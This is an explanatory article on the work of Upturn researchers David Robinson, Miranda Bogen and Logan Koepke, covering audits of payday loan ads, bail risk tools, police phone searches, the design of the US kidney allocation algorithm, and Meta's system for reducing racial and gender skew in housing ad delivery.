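# David Robinson, Miranda Bogen and Logan Koepke: from Upturn to AI policy

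## What is Upturn, and what did Robinson, Bogen and Koepke do there?

Upturn is a nonprofit organization in Washington, DC, that studies how technology affects civil rights. Harlan Yu and David Robinson founded it in 2011. Upturn (2025) lists its fields as housing, jobs, credit, policing and the criminal courts, and it works on them with civil rights groups. Its staff usually find out how a system works, then take their findings to the companies, regulators, legislators or judges who can change it.

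David Robinson, Miranda Bogen and Logan Koepke made their names at Upturn. Robinson has since written *Voices in the Code*, a book about how the United States allocates donated kidneys, and joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bogen went to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and then to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group. Koepke stayed at Upturn.

Robinson led Upturn before spending 2018 to 2021 as a visiting scientist at Cornell, where he developed the book. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson*, a profile from before his move to OpenAI, lists his next positions as being at the University of California, Berkeley, and on the faculty of Apple's in-house university. Bogen was a senior policy analyst at Upturn and published there in 2018 and 2019. ITIF's *Miranda Bogen*, the think tank's speaker page for a May 2025 event, lists her as founding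 director of CDT's AI Governance Lab, after running responsible AI work at Meta. Koepke's first Upturn project came out in 2015, and in November 2025 his social media profile still listed him as senior project director there (Koepke, 2025).

### Disparate impact, sensitive data and audits

Much of Upturn's work relies on disparate impact, a doctrine in US civil rights law. Under it, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more than others, even without proof of intent to discriminate. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, a landlord might apply the same rule to all applicants, rejecting anyone with an eviction filing. If Black applicants have such filings more often, the rule may be illegal unless the landlord has a good enough reason for it and no less harmful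 rule would serve the same purpose. The doctrine matters for algorithms because a statistical model has no intent to prove. When the federal housing department proposed in 2019 to rewrite its disparate impact rule, Upturn objected that the new version would make it harder for people to challenge the effects of such models.

Showing a disparate impact means comparing outcomes across groups, which requires sensitive attribute data, meaning records or estimates of traits such as race. A lender that has never recorded its customers' race cannot tell whether its model turns down Black applicants more often. Bogen worked on this problem with her colleague Aaron Rieke and Shazeda Ahmed in *Awareness in Practice* (2019), which describes how and when US companies in employment, credit and health care collect or infer such traits to check for discrimination. Inferred traits can be wrong, and in 2022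 Rieke and others tested several methods of guessing race against Uber riders' self-reported race.

An algorithmic audit is a check, by insiders or outsiders, of how a system behaves in use and whom it affects. Upturn has mostly been an outsider. Outside auditors don't have the model and data that insiders have, so they have to pose as users or ask for documents. Posing as a user carries some legal risk. In a 2020 brief to the Supreme Court, Rieke, Koepke and two colleagues argued that the law should not be read to make breaking a website's terms of service a federal crime, because that would scare off people who test sites for discrimination.

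### Payday loan ads

Koepke's first project at Upturn was an outside test of this kind. Payday loans are small, short-term loans at very high interest, and borrowers who cannot repay on time keep paying fees to renew them. Pressman's *Google Banning Advertising by Payday Lenders* (2016) cites a Pew survey that found the average borrower spent $520 a year in fees to borrow $375 repeatedly. About half of US states limit the loans. Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), by Rieke and Koepke, explained how online lenders were reaching people in those states anyway.

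They did it through a trade in "leads," the details of people who have shown interest in a loan. Rieke and Koepke follow an invented borrower, Becky, a receptionist in Philadelphia who tells a search engine that she needs money for her bills. She clicks on an ad, and the website that placed it pays the search engine $10. The website collects her bank details and sells them for $75 to a larger firm, which auctions them to a lender for $150. Becky borrows $500 and repays $1,200, while both middlemen keep selling her data to other businesses. Businesses in this market were already using data on sensitive attributes to find customers. One mailing list for sale purportedly contained Hispanic mortgage holders who were good targets for payday loans.

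Between July and October 2015, Rieke and Koepke searched Google and Bing through a service that made their computers appear to be in Pennsylvania, New York or Vermont, all states with strict lending laws. They typed phrases such as "need money to pay rent," clicked on the ads and filled in the forms with test data and local addresses. They found many payday ads in each state. Nearly all came from lead sellers, whose forms almost always accepted the data. Rieke and Koepke never entered a valid bank account, so they never completed a loan application, and the test cannot show how many residents of those states ended up borrowing. It did show that the platforms' rules were not keeping the ads out. Google's policy was to show payday ads only on searches for payday loans or similar terms, but the ads also appeared on a search for help with rent.

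*Led Astray* gave the platforms three options. They could carry on as before. They could pay people to check each advertiser's licenses, much as Google already required certification for online pharmacies. Or they could adopt a blunter rule that software could apply on its own, either banning payday ads outright, as Facebook had done that August, or blocking them in the stricter states. Rieke and Koepke leaned toward the blunt rule because existing policy called for a legal judgment about each ad in each state, which no platform could make at scale.

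On May 11, 2016, Google announced in *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products* (Graff, 2016) that from July 13 it would refuse ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with an annual rate of 36% or more.

Upturn's staff profile of Koepke says that his project "led Google to ban payday loan ads." Rieke claimed less in *Google was right to get tough on payday loan ads*, writing that Upturn belonged to a coalition that had worked with Google on the policy, and that its report had helped spark the conversation. Americans for Financial Reform's *Google Explainer* (2016) names Upturn as one of many groups, including the NAACP, and Common Sense Media's *Kids Action Applauds Google for Banning Payday Lending Ads* also credits talks between Google and the coalition. Rieke's account seems safer, especially since Facebook had already acted and a federal regulator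 was considering its own lending rule.

The lenders' trade group called the ban discriminatory and a form of censorship because it did not distinguish licensed lenders from bad actors. *Led Astray* had already acknowledged that a rule simple enough for software to apply would also block some lawful advertising. In October 2016, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Drop Of More Payday Loan Ads* reported that payday advertisers were still finding loopholes, and that the number of their ads then fell sharply from one day to the next.

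### Bail and hiring

Robinson and Koepke's joint work was on the criminal courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many places that wanted to jail fewer people adopted pretrial risk assessment instruments, which use records of past defendants to forecast who can safely go free. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), an article that Upturn summarizes in its catalogue of work, Koepke and Robinson argued that these tools could undermine the reforms they were part of.

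Bail reform often introduces measures that make defendants less risky to release, such as text-message reminders of court dates, but the tools learn from cases that predate those measures. Suppose that 20 in 100 defendants of a certain type used to miss court, and that reminders cut the number to 12. A tool trained on the old data will still forecast 20, and a judge who sees that figure may detain people whom the reform has made safe to release. Koepke and Robinson call such forecasts "zombie predictions." The mistake can also go unnoticed, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show up in court and prove the forecast wrong.

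The size of the error is an empirical question that depends on how well the reforms work, and newer data would shrink it. The argument is strongest where courts treat a score as an absolute level of danger, because a tool could overstate everyone's risk and still rank defendants in the right order.

Koepke grew more opposed to the tools over the next two years. In December 2018 he told California's Judicial Council that its proposed rules on them needed significant changes. A year later, as part of a MacArthur Foundation project, he and Robinson published a brief on why many civil rights advocates opposed the tools and how to reform bail without them. By January 2020 he was urging Pennsylvania's Supreme Court not to order such a tool for Philadelphia.

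Bogen studied hiring. She and Rieke wrote *Help Wanted* (2018), which examined the software that employers use at successive stages of recruitment, and she made the case to managers in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article. Tools that act early, such as those that decide who sees a job ad, can work quite differently from tools that score applicants later, so an employer who checks only the final choice will miss people who never heard of the job. She concluded that predictive hiring technology is far more likely to erode equity than to promote it. She also joined Rieke and Koepke in a November 2018 court brief against Facebook, arguing that the company itself helped steer housing ads by protected traits.

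### Phone searches

Upturn relied on public records requests for its work on policing. In *Mass Extraction*, Koepke, Weil and colleagues (2020) asked how many phones police could open with mobile device forensic tools, and who was opening them. These devices and software copy a phone's contents, often by getting around its security, and let police search the copy. Public debate had centered on the rare phones that police could not open.

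They sent more than 110 requests to state and local agencies. Slides that Upturn (2021) prepared for defense lawyers show that the requests sought purchase records, records of use, and policies. According to Criminal Legal News' *Report Shows Cellphone Searches Common*, the effort began in February 2019 and yielded more than 12,000 pages. The researchers also searched government spending sites and grant databases. When the New York Police Department refused to hand over its records of use, Upturn sued.

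At least 2,000 agencies across all 50 states and the District of Columbia had bought the tools. Each of the 50 largest police departments had bought them or had easy access to them. Since 2015, state and local agencies had carried out hundreds of thousands of extractions, often without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they arrest, but they can avoid the requirement by getting the owner to sign a consent form. The cases included shoplifting, graffiti and public intoxication. Few departments had detailed policies on using the tools.

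The figure of 2,000 is a minimum based on purchases, so it is firm evidence of who has the tools but weaker evidence of how each agency uses them. *Mass Extraction* infers a racial gap from general patterns of policing ("more than likely") but does not measure it. Koepke and colleagues would prefer that police not use the tools at all, but as first steps they proposed a ban on consent searches of phones, public logs of the tools' use, and rules for deleting data.

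No single company could grant those requests, and the follow-up was more scattered than with Google. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers based a 2021 training session, *Search, Seize, and Extract*, on the findings. In 2022 Upturn staff took the research to the city councils of Washington, D.C., and Seattle and to Connecticut's Supreme Court.

### Home care and a new director

Upturn has since turned to public benefits. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, covers home care for over 5 million people a year, according to KFF's *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025*. Applicants generally must need a nursing-home level of care, which each state defines for itself. In October 2025 Osman, Paul and Weil compared the rules of four states and Washington, DC, in *Calculated Need*, using records requests and documents agencies had released. An assessor fills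 in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm turns some of the answers into a yes or no. Osman and colleagues ran the answers of one real person, who had lost eligibility in Missouri, through all five algorithms. The person qualified in Nebraska and Mississippi but not in New Jersey, Missouri or DC.

One case proves that the rules differ, but not how many people would qualify under one set of rules and not another. Missouri gives some idea of the stakes. Emily Paul, one of the three researchers, told Broderick (2025), in *Algorithms used to determine Medicaid eligibility for home care vary widely among states*, that a colleague had audited a draft algorithm the state published for comment and found that 66% of currently eligible people in a sample would lose their eligibility. Missouri revised the draft and then expected 8% to 9% to lose it. That is a large improvement from a technical correction,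 and it is slightly at odds with the conclusion of *Calculated Need* that no such algorithm can be good, only more or less harmful. Paul thinks agencies and their contractors adjust eligibility up or down to control costs. Missouri could therefore tighten its criteria again.

The same month, Yu announced that he would step down in 2026. Upturn (2026) named Tina M. Park as his successor on April 17, and she took over on May 11. Yu has a doctorate in computer science, while Park is a sociologist who ran inclusive research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with industry members, and later contributed to the Luddite Lab Resource Hub at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In her first statement, she spoke of holding "powerful interests" accountable for harm "from the streets of Minneapolis to Gaza." This suggests that Upturn may move closer to organizers and be less inclined to offer companies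 a list of options like the one in *Led Astray*, though a press release is thin evidence. The shift seems to have started before Park arrived, since *Calculated Need*, which came out while Yu was still in charge, already treated the algorithm as a political tool and called for universal care.

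## How was the US kidney allocation algorithm made, and what did Robinson learn from it?

When David Robinson spoke at Data & Society, a research institute, about 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney. National software was matching about 15,000 kidneys a year from deceased donors to patients. People can live on dialysis while they wait, with a machine cleaning their blood for some 12 hours a week, but a fifth of them die in the first year. Blood type and immune reactions rule out some recipients for each kidney, but many suitable ones remain, and medical criteria alone don't determine which of them should get it.

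Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) is a history of how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the kidney allocation algorithm between 2004 and 2014. At Upturn he had mostly seen software make such decisions badly. Then two of his law students wrote a term paper on organ transplants, where people had for years used the safeguards that scholars recommend.

The moral question of who should get scarce kidney treatment is older than the software. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, invented a Teflon tube that let patients have dialysis indefinitely, but he had only four machines. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of seven laypeople chose among those patients. *Life* magazine caused an outcry by reporting that the committee favored male breadwinners with children, according to *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), a blog post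 excerpting an article Robinson adapted from the book. The committee lasted only a few years, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it. Robinson still admires the committee for admitting that the choice was not purely technical. The problem returned in the early 1980s, when a new drug made transplants between strangers practical, because money could buy more dialysis machines but not more donated kidneys.

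### Ten years, three proposals

The National Organ Transplant Act, which Congress passed in 1984, called for a national computer system to match organs with patients according to "medical criteria." The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. During the period Robinson studied, a nonprofit called the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the network, and a separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyzed the results.

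The old rules relied mainly on waiting time. Weimer and Wilk (2019), in *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality*, a peer-reviewed history of the reform, explain that the rules considered whether a kidney was a biological match for the patient but took little account of its quality. An elderly patient could receive a kidney that would have worked for decades after that patient's death, while a young patient could receive a worn one and later need another.

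The first proposal was to rank patients by "life years from transplant," or LYFT. The software would estimate how long each patient would live with a transplant and how long on dialysis, then subtract the second number from the first. Suppose a 25-year-old could expect to live 35 more years with a transplant and 15 on dialysis, while a 60-year-old could expect 12 years with a transplant and 5 on dialysis. The younger patient would gain 20 years and the older one 7, so the younger patient would go first. Many doctors liked the idea because it counted every year of life equally.

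In February 2007 hundreds of people involved in kidney transplants met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the LYFT proposal. In the Registry's simulations, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties rose from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties fell by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told the meeting that this was unfair because he had looked after himself and kept his kidneys working for decades, and the plan would penalize him for needing a transplant late. LYFT would also have favored patients who were healthier to begin with, who tended to be richer and whiter.

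Robinson told Data & Society that the network abandoned the plan after this meeting, which makes the speech sound more decisive than it was. In a later panel discussion, which Hendrix (2023) transcribed under the title *Voices in the Code*, Robinson said that LYFT remained the main idea until 2009 and that the network dropped it partly because of objections like Grawe's, which many other patients and advocates shared.

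The second proposal would have kept each age group's chances of getting a kidney roughly the same but changed who got which kidney. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. For the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the donor and recipient would be within 15 years of each other in age. The government objected that such explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

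The third proposal became the Kidney Allocation System, which has been in force since December 4, 2014. It kept the matching for the best fifth of kidneys and went back to relying mostly on waiting time for the rest. Weimer and Wilk see the result as a large gain in efficiency, while Robinson stresses that the doctors who wanted the most efficient system lost. Both are right, because the new rules gave more weight to total benefit than the old ones did, but much less than LYFT would have.

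### How the rules rank patients

The ranking starts with the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which estimates how long a donor's kidney is likely to work once transplanted. It runs from 0% to 100%, and a lower score means the kidney is likely to last longer.

Each adult patient has a corresponding score, Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS), on which lower means a longer expected life after a transplant. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives this formula, here with shorter names for the variables:

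```
Raw EPTS = 0.047 × A − 0.015 × D × A
         + 0.398 × T − 0.237 × D × T
         + 0.315 × ln(Y + 1) − 0.099 × D × ln(Y + 1)
         + 0.130 × N − 0.348 × D × N
         + 1.262 × D
```

A is the patient's age minus 25, or zero for anyone younger than 25. Y is years on dialysis. D equals 1 if the patient has diabetes, T if the patient has had any earlier organ transplant, and N if the patient has not started dialysis; otherwise each is 0. Each year the network updates a table, most recently OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025), that converts the raw score to a percentage by comparing it with the scores of all adults on the waiting list.

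Take two invented patients, neither of whom has had a transplant:

| | Aged 30, no diabetes, 1 year on dialysis | Aged 60, diabetes, 4 years on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.047 × 5 = 0.235 | (0.047 − 0.015) × 35 = 1.120 |
| Dialysis | 0.315 × ln 2 = 0.218 | (0.315 − 0.099) × ln 5 = 0.348 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| Raw EPTS | 0.453 | 2.730 |
| EPTS score | 3% | 83% |

If a kidney has a KDPI of 20% or less, patients with an EPTS of 20% or less come before other adults in the same geographic area. The 30-year-old therefore has priority over the 60-year-old for the best kidneys. EPTS does not affect priority for the other 80% of kidneys.

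Within each group, the software ranks patients by points. Patients earn points for time spent waiting and for having an immune system that would reject most donors' kidneys. Children and close tissue matches also get extra priority. If our two patients were otherwise alike, the 60-year-old would rank higher for an ordinary kidney, having waited four years rather than one. Offers are made in ranked order to each patient's medical team, which can decline.

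The committee that commissioned EPTS asked for only four factors so that people could understand the score. Using so few made it only slightly less accurate. Given two recipients, one of whom outlived the other, the score correctly identifies the longer-lived one about 69% of the time, compared with 72% for a model with every available factor and 50% for a coin toss. The score is poor at distinguishing between similar patients, which is a good reason to use it only to sort patients into two broad groups.

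Diabetes makes a large difference, however. By the same formula and table, a patient with one year on dialysis and no earlier transplant drops out of the top 20% at about age 53 without diabetes, and at about 28 with it. One objection to LYFT was that it would put people at a disadvantage for having illnesses that poor access to care makes more common. The compromise still had that problem, but only for the best fifth of kidneys.

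The new rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list later. The old rules counted from the day a doctor put the patient on the list, which gave an advantage to people with good doctors. If two people both began dialysis in 2010, and one joined the list at once and the other in 2013, the old rules would have credited them with five years and two years by 2015. The new rules would credit both with five. Some of the old advantage remains, because patients whose kidney function falls low enough can start accumulating time before they need dialysis, provided that a doctor has listed them.

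Robinson presents a chart of monthly transplant rates by race, on which the gap narrows considerably after 2014. He credits the new way of counting waiting time. That is plausible, but a before-and-after chart cannot separate the effect of one rule from the effects of everything else that changed that year. Part of the improvement may also have been temporary, because patients who had spent years on dialysis before joining the list all moved up at once, and the effect would shrink after they received transplants. The chart also covers only people on the list.

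### Who was heard, and what it cost

Robinson groups the safeguards that experts recommend for important algorithms into public participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. In the kidney case, these safeguards depended on one another. For example, Grawe could object to LYFT because the Registry had forecast its effects and drawn them on a chart that a layperson could read.

The argument for public participation is that the outcome changed. In 2022, congressional oversight of UNOS revealed executives' emails, including one in which the chief executive compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. Robinson replied that in the case he studied, the experts had wanted one thing and got something profoundly different, and that some were still angry about it. This is decent evidence that the meetings mattered, though the age discrimination law that stopped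 the second proposal might have stopped LYFT too.

Robinson found that people changed their minds as they argued, though he had begun by thinking of public opinion as a raw material to collect. It took ten years for them to accept a compromise that nobody had wanted at the start. Patients who stood to gain from the new waiting-time clock had to wait until the whole package was ready, even though the clock was not part of the main dispute.

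The outreach was haphazard, and Robinson does not recommend it as a model. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group. Another activist got involved because his kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. People also had to be able to fly to a hotel and give up a day. Robinson contrasts this with budget meetings in Brazil where organizers provided child care and food.

The people most clearly missing were those who never reach the waiting list, whom no change to the ranking can help. The government grades transplant centers on their results, so a center has reason to avoid patients who might struggle to get to checkups or have nobody at home to help them recover. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson recalled one surgeon's fear that being "a 95% surgeon in a 97% world" would get the center shut down.

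Participation can also produce answers that its supporters dislike. Robinson cites surveys in which the public wanted to put former alcoholics lower on the list for livers, even when those patients would do better with the transplant. He suggests that advocates for giving affected communities a say should ask whether they are committed to the process or to the result they expect.

Robinson changed his mind about transparency. Earlier in his career, he argued that more people would take part if governments published the underlying data. He now thinks somebody also has to pay for plain-language summaries, graphs and annual reports. Whoever writes these has a good deal of power. J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor on the panel, made a similar point about framing the debate as equity against utility, saying that whoever defines those words can leave out some people's concerns. Robinson accepts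 the risk because most patients could never do the analysis themselves, but he wants the raw data open so that critics can check the analysis.

He also credits the experts with recognizing moral choices inside technical ones. UNOS data scientists once called him to ask how many decimal places an allocation score should have. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that a difference in the fourteenth decimal place has no medical meaning, so using it to choose between two patients is effectively random, even though it looks like a measurement. He calls this use of numbers a "moral anesthetic," but he doesn't think it is always bad, since people who make such choices every day may need some way to cope.

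Forecasting worked well for age because the Registry modeled age. But simulation can only test rules that people have already thought of. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the tools for improving these policies have advanced little since simulation was introduced in 1995.

Robinson likes that one body runs the system and another checks it, but auditing had a different weakness. When analysts compared the factors that should not affect a patient's chances, the geographic zone where the patient lived had by far the largest effect. Median waits for a kidney were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Yet Robinson found almost no discussion of geography in thousands of pages of records from the reform.

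### What changed after 2014

A lawsuit led to the end of the zones. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, argued that only an arbitrary border allowed a nearby lung in New Jersey to go to a less urgent patient there. Within days the network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

Robinson calls this the twist that spoiled his tidy story, and he concludes that participation does not always bring power. He agrees with the outcome but not the method, in which a leading law firm working for free gave a judge a 300-page crash course on transplants and asked for an immediate order. The contrast between ten years and a few days is less stark for kidneys, because their 57 zones lasted until 2021, when the network replaced them with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Patients inside the circle now come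 first, with exceptions for very hard-to-match patients and perfect tissue matches. Researchers have since raised the concern that the wider circles slow placement and increase the number of unused kidneys.

The EPTS formula does not include race, but race had affected the system in less visible ways. Early rules gave great weight to tissue matching, which tended to favor white patients because tissue types partly follow ancestry and most donors were white. The network reduced that weight over time. Race also affected the equation doctors used to estimate kidney function from a blood test. According to ConsultantLive, a medical news site, the equation assigned Black patients values about 16% to 18% higher, based on 1990s studies that assumed they had more muscle. If a white patient's reading was 20, a Black patient with the same test result would have a reading of about 23, and so would look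 healthier and could start earning waiting time later. In 2021 two kidney organizations recommended an equation without race, and the network later gave waiting time back to Black patients on the list.

The next big reform was supposed to be "continuous distribution," which would replace the separate groups and hard cutoffs with a single points total for each patient. A patient would no longer lose priority all at once by living just outside a circle or scoring 21% instead of 20%. In September 2023, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024), the board expanded the project's goals to include fewer unused kidneys and fewer transplants "out of sequence." In those transplants, the organization that recovered a kidney skips patients on the ranked list, usually to place the kidney before it deteriorates.

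Those transplants are now a serious problem for anyone who cares about the ranking, because a decade of argument over its order matters less when so many kidneys do not follow it. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) discusses a cohort study that counted 4,595 of them in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants of kidneys from deceased donors. Over the period studied, the median place at which organizations left the list fell from 393rd to 28th. It is hard to believe that a kidney is difficult to place after 28 offers if organizations once made nearly 400.

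The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency in charge, reviewed the practice and told the network to pause its work on continuous distribution until it had fixed the problem. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) lists three draft proposals, including a formal fast track for hard-to-place kidneys. OPTN (2026) recorded at the board's January 2026 meeting that all three were still conceptual and had not gone out for public comment. The 2014 design, with its later amendments, was therefore still in use, although the plan had been to replace it by then.

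HRSA has also separated the network's board from its contractor, which should make the board more independent. It is moving the network's and the Registry's data into one government system. This may make the data more consistent, but it gives the government more control over the information that outside checks depend on. Some patients are also dissatisfied with their influence. In a February 2026 letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee, which includes community representatives.

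### Would this work for private or general-purpose AI?

Published reviews of the book have been positive. DemocracySpot's *Voices in the Code* (2022) welcomed a story about building a good algorithm in a debate that dwells on bad ones, and Venkatachalapathy (2025), in *Participatory Engineering of Algorithmic Social Technologies*, draws broader lessons for regulation from the book. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, raised sharper doubts on the panel. She warned that designers easily treat one patient as speaking for all patients, and that adding more perspectives can cause serious delay.

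When Princeton Alumni Weekly asked Robinson whether the same ideas apply to private organizations, he said that it depends, and that a taxpayer-funded university has more reason to explain its admissions algorithm than a private one does.

The kidney case had advantages that most companies' systems lack. Federal law required a single national system, and the network had to publish its rules and take comments. Patients already had doctors and associations that could tell them about a meeting. The Registry could also follow each transplant and record how long the recipient lived. By contrast, a job applicant rejected by an employer's software may not know that software was involved. A similar process would be even harder for a general-purpose AI model. Its uses are so varied that no single chart could show who gains and who loses, and a company may replace the model several times in the years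 the process takes.

Robinson makes one argument to the contrary. Careful governance costs less per decision when it covers many decisions, so the people running a system that makes millions of them could afford better analysis and more public meetings than the kidney network ever had. But the kidney network acted under a legal mandate, and they may not be required to spend the money.

Raji's alternative was to rely less on getting the design right in advance. She would give outside auditors access and let people challenge decisions afterward, as researchers on hiring software have increasingly proposed. This seems the most promising part of the kidney model for private AI, since an auditor can start work without finding a representative group of everyone affected. It would still need legal force, because the kidney network had good auditors and public data, yet its zones stayed in place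 until patients could go to court.

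## What did Robinson and Bogen do inside OpenAI and Meta?

Much more is public about Miranda Bogen's work at Meta than about David Robinson's at OpenAI. Bogen had helped investigate Meta's advertising system before she joined the company, so readers can also compare what she argued from outside with what Meta went on to build.

### The 2019 ad study

The early debate about discrimination in online ads was mostly about targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity." Bogen and her colleagues looked instead at ad delivery, the platform's choice of which users within the advertiser's target audience see an ad. Facebook runs an auction whenever it has space for an ad, and favors ads it expects the user to respond to. If its software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad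 for a lumber job, men will see the ad more often, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this in *Discrimination through optimization*. Bogen and Aaron Rieke were two of the six authors, and early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, had inspired the project. The team spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To test the effect of an ad's content, they kept the target audience, budget and timing the same and changed only the ad and the website it linked to. Any difference in who saw the ads had to come from how Facebook delivered them.

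Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people they reached but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which list it. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from other parts, so they could infer viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported. For the housing ads, they also used a second list with the areas reversed, in case people in different cities wanted different homes.

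They advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different images for each. The audience for the lumber ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads.

For housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51% to over 72%, depending on whether the ad offered a sale or a rental and how expensive the home seemed. A generic ad with no housing content also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, although the list was half white. The evidence of skew is therefore the difference between ads that targeted the same people at the same time. An uneven audience for a single ad isn't enough, since Black voters on the list may have been easier to match to Facebook accounts or online more often.

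Much of the skew seemed to come from Facebook's software analyzing the image. The researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a blank square but a computer could still detect the contents. When they targeted all US adults, the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects still went to an audience about 60% male, compared with 45% for the stereotypically female ones. Budget also affected who saw the ads. Ads with very small budgets reached audiences over 55% male, while ads with large budgets reached audiences under 45% male, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Turning off the predictions about who will click would therefore not remove all of the skew.

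The researchers ran these ads themselves, so the results cannot show how a typical employer's ads perform. Ali and colleagues also declined to call every skew wrong. A cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women is unlikely to break any law, but a skewed job or housing ad might. They suggested several remedies, including turning off optimization for some ads or constraining it to meet a standard of fairness. Facebook's parent company, later renamed Meta, eventually chose to constrain optimization.

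### Finding out users' race

Such a constraint requires at least a rough idea of the audience's race, which Facebook did not record. In *Awareness in Practice* (2019), Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed found that US law is inconsistent about when companies may collect such data. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex. Most other consumer lenders may not, because regulators feared that collecting the data would encourage discrimination. Private employers with 100 or more workers must report the makeup of their workforce. Health insurers mostly have no such duty, but many began voluntarily estimating their members' race to find gaps in care.

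In 2013, federal regulators found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Without records of borrowers' race, the regulators did not know exactly who those people were. To decide who should get a refund, they used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and address. Some white borrowers received checks by mistake.

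Bogen and colleagues described useful precautions for companies that collect or infer race, such as keeping estimates as probabilities, storing them apart from other data, and committing to use them only to fight discrimination. They did not settle when companies should collect or infer it. Facebook had just promised civil rights groups that it would study bias in its algorithms, and Bogen and colleagues warned that this research would "likely be impossible" unless the company collected or inferred users' sensitive attributes.

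At Meta, Bogen worked on this problem and co-wrote a 2021 company report on assessing fairness by race with four others. Meta adopted BISG with extra privacy protections. Insurers and regulators already used BISG, so Meta could have found the method without her. But Meta used the estimates only in aggregate and for a limited purpose, which is close to the practice she and her Upturn colleagues had described.

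### How Meta's system works

In March 2019, days before the ad study came out, the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to choose who received housing ads. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the most the law allowed. The sum was trivial for Meta. Its more serious obligations were to stop using one of its audience-building tools for housing ads and to develop a new way of delivering them, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case.

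The result was the Variance Reduction System. It starts with the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The system compares that audience's makeup, weighted by how many ads each person sees, with the makeup of the people seeing this particular ad. Take an invented ad:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
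| Share of eligible audience | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the ad's views | 62% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Gap | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The "variance" is half the sum of the gaps, here (12 + 8 + 4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 12%. This means 12 of every 100 views would have to move from white users to Black and Hispanic users for the ad to match its eligible audience. Under the targets that Meta and the government agreed on in January 2023, 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views had to have a variance by race of no more than 10%, and 91.7% had to meet the same limit by gender.

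To count views by race, Meta looks up the surnames and ZIP codes of an ad's viewers in batches. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Meta adds the results to running totals for the ad and then clears the batch. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from them. Because noise would make the counts for the smallest groups unreliable, the system combines Asian, Native American and multiracial users into one category, and it cannot correct a skew that affects only one of them.

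The system then changes the ad's chances in the auction. Normally, Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the likelihood that the user will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total. If an ad has gone too often to men, the system can raise its bid for users who seem likely to narrow the gap. It uses a summary of each user's past activity, without receiving any individual's gender or race, and has learned from simulations which adjustments tend to help. The privacy protection is partial because the method would not work if those summaries had no connection to gender or race.

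After each batch of views, the system measures the gap again and adjusts. Meta's 2023 white paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* gives the example of measuring every 15 views, which would allow 1,000 corrections for an ad with 15,000 views but only 10 for an ad with 150. Larger batches would protect privacy better but leave fewer chances to correct the skew.

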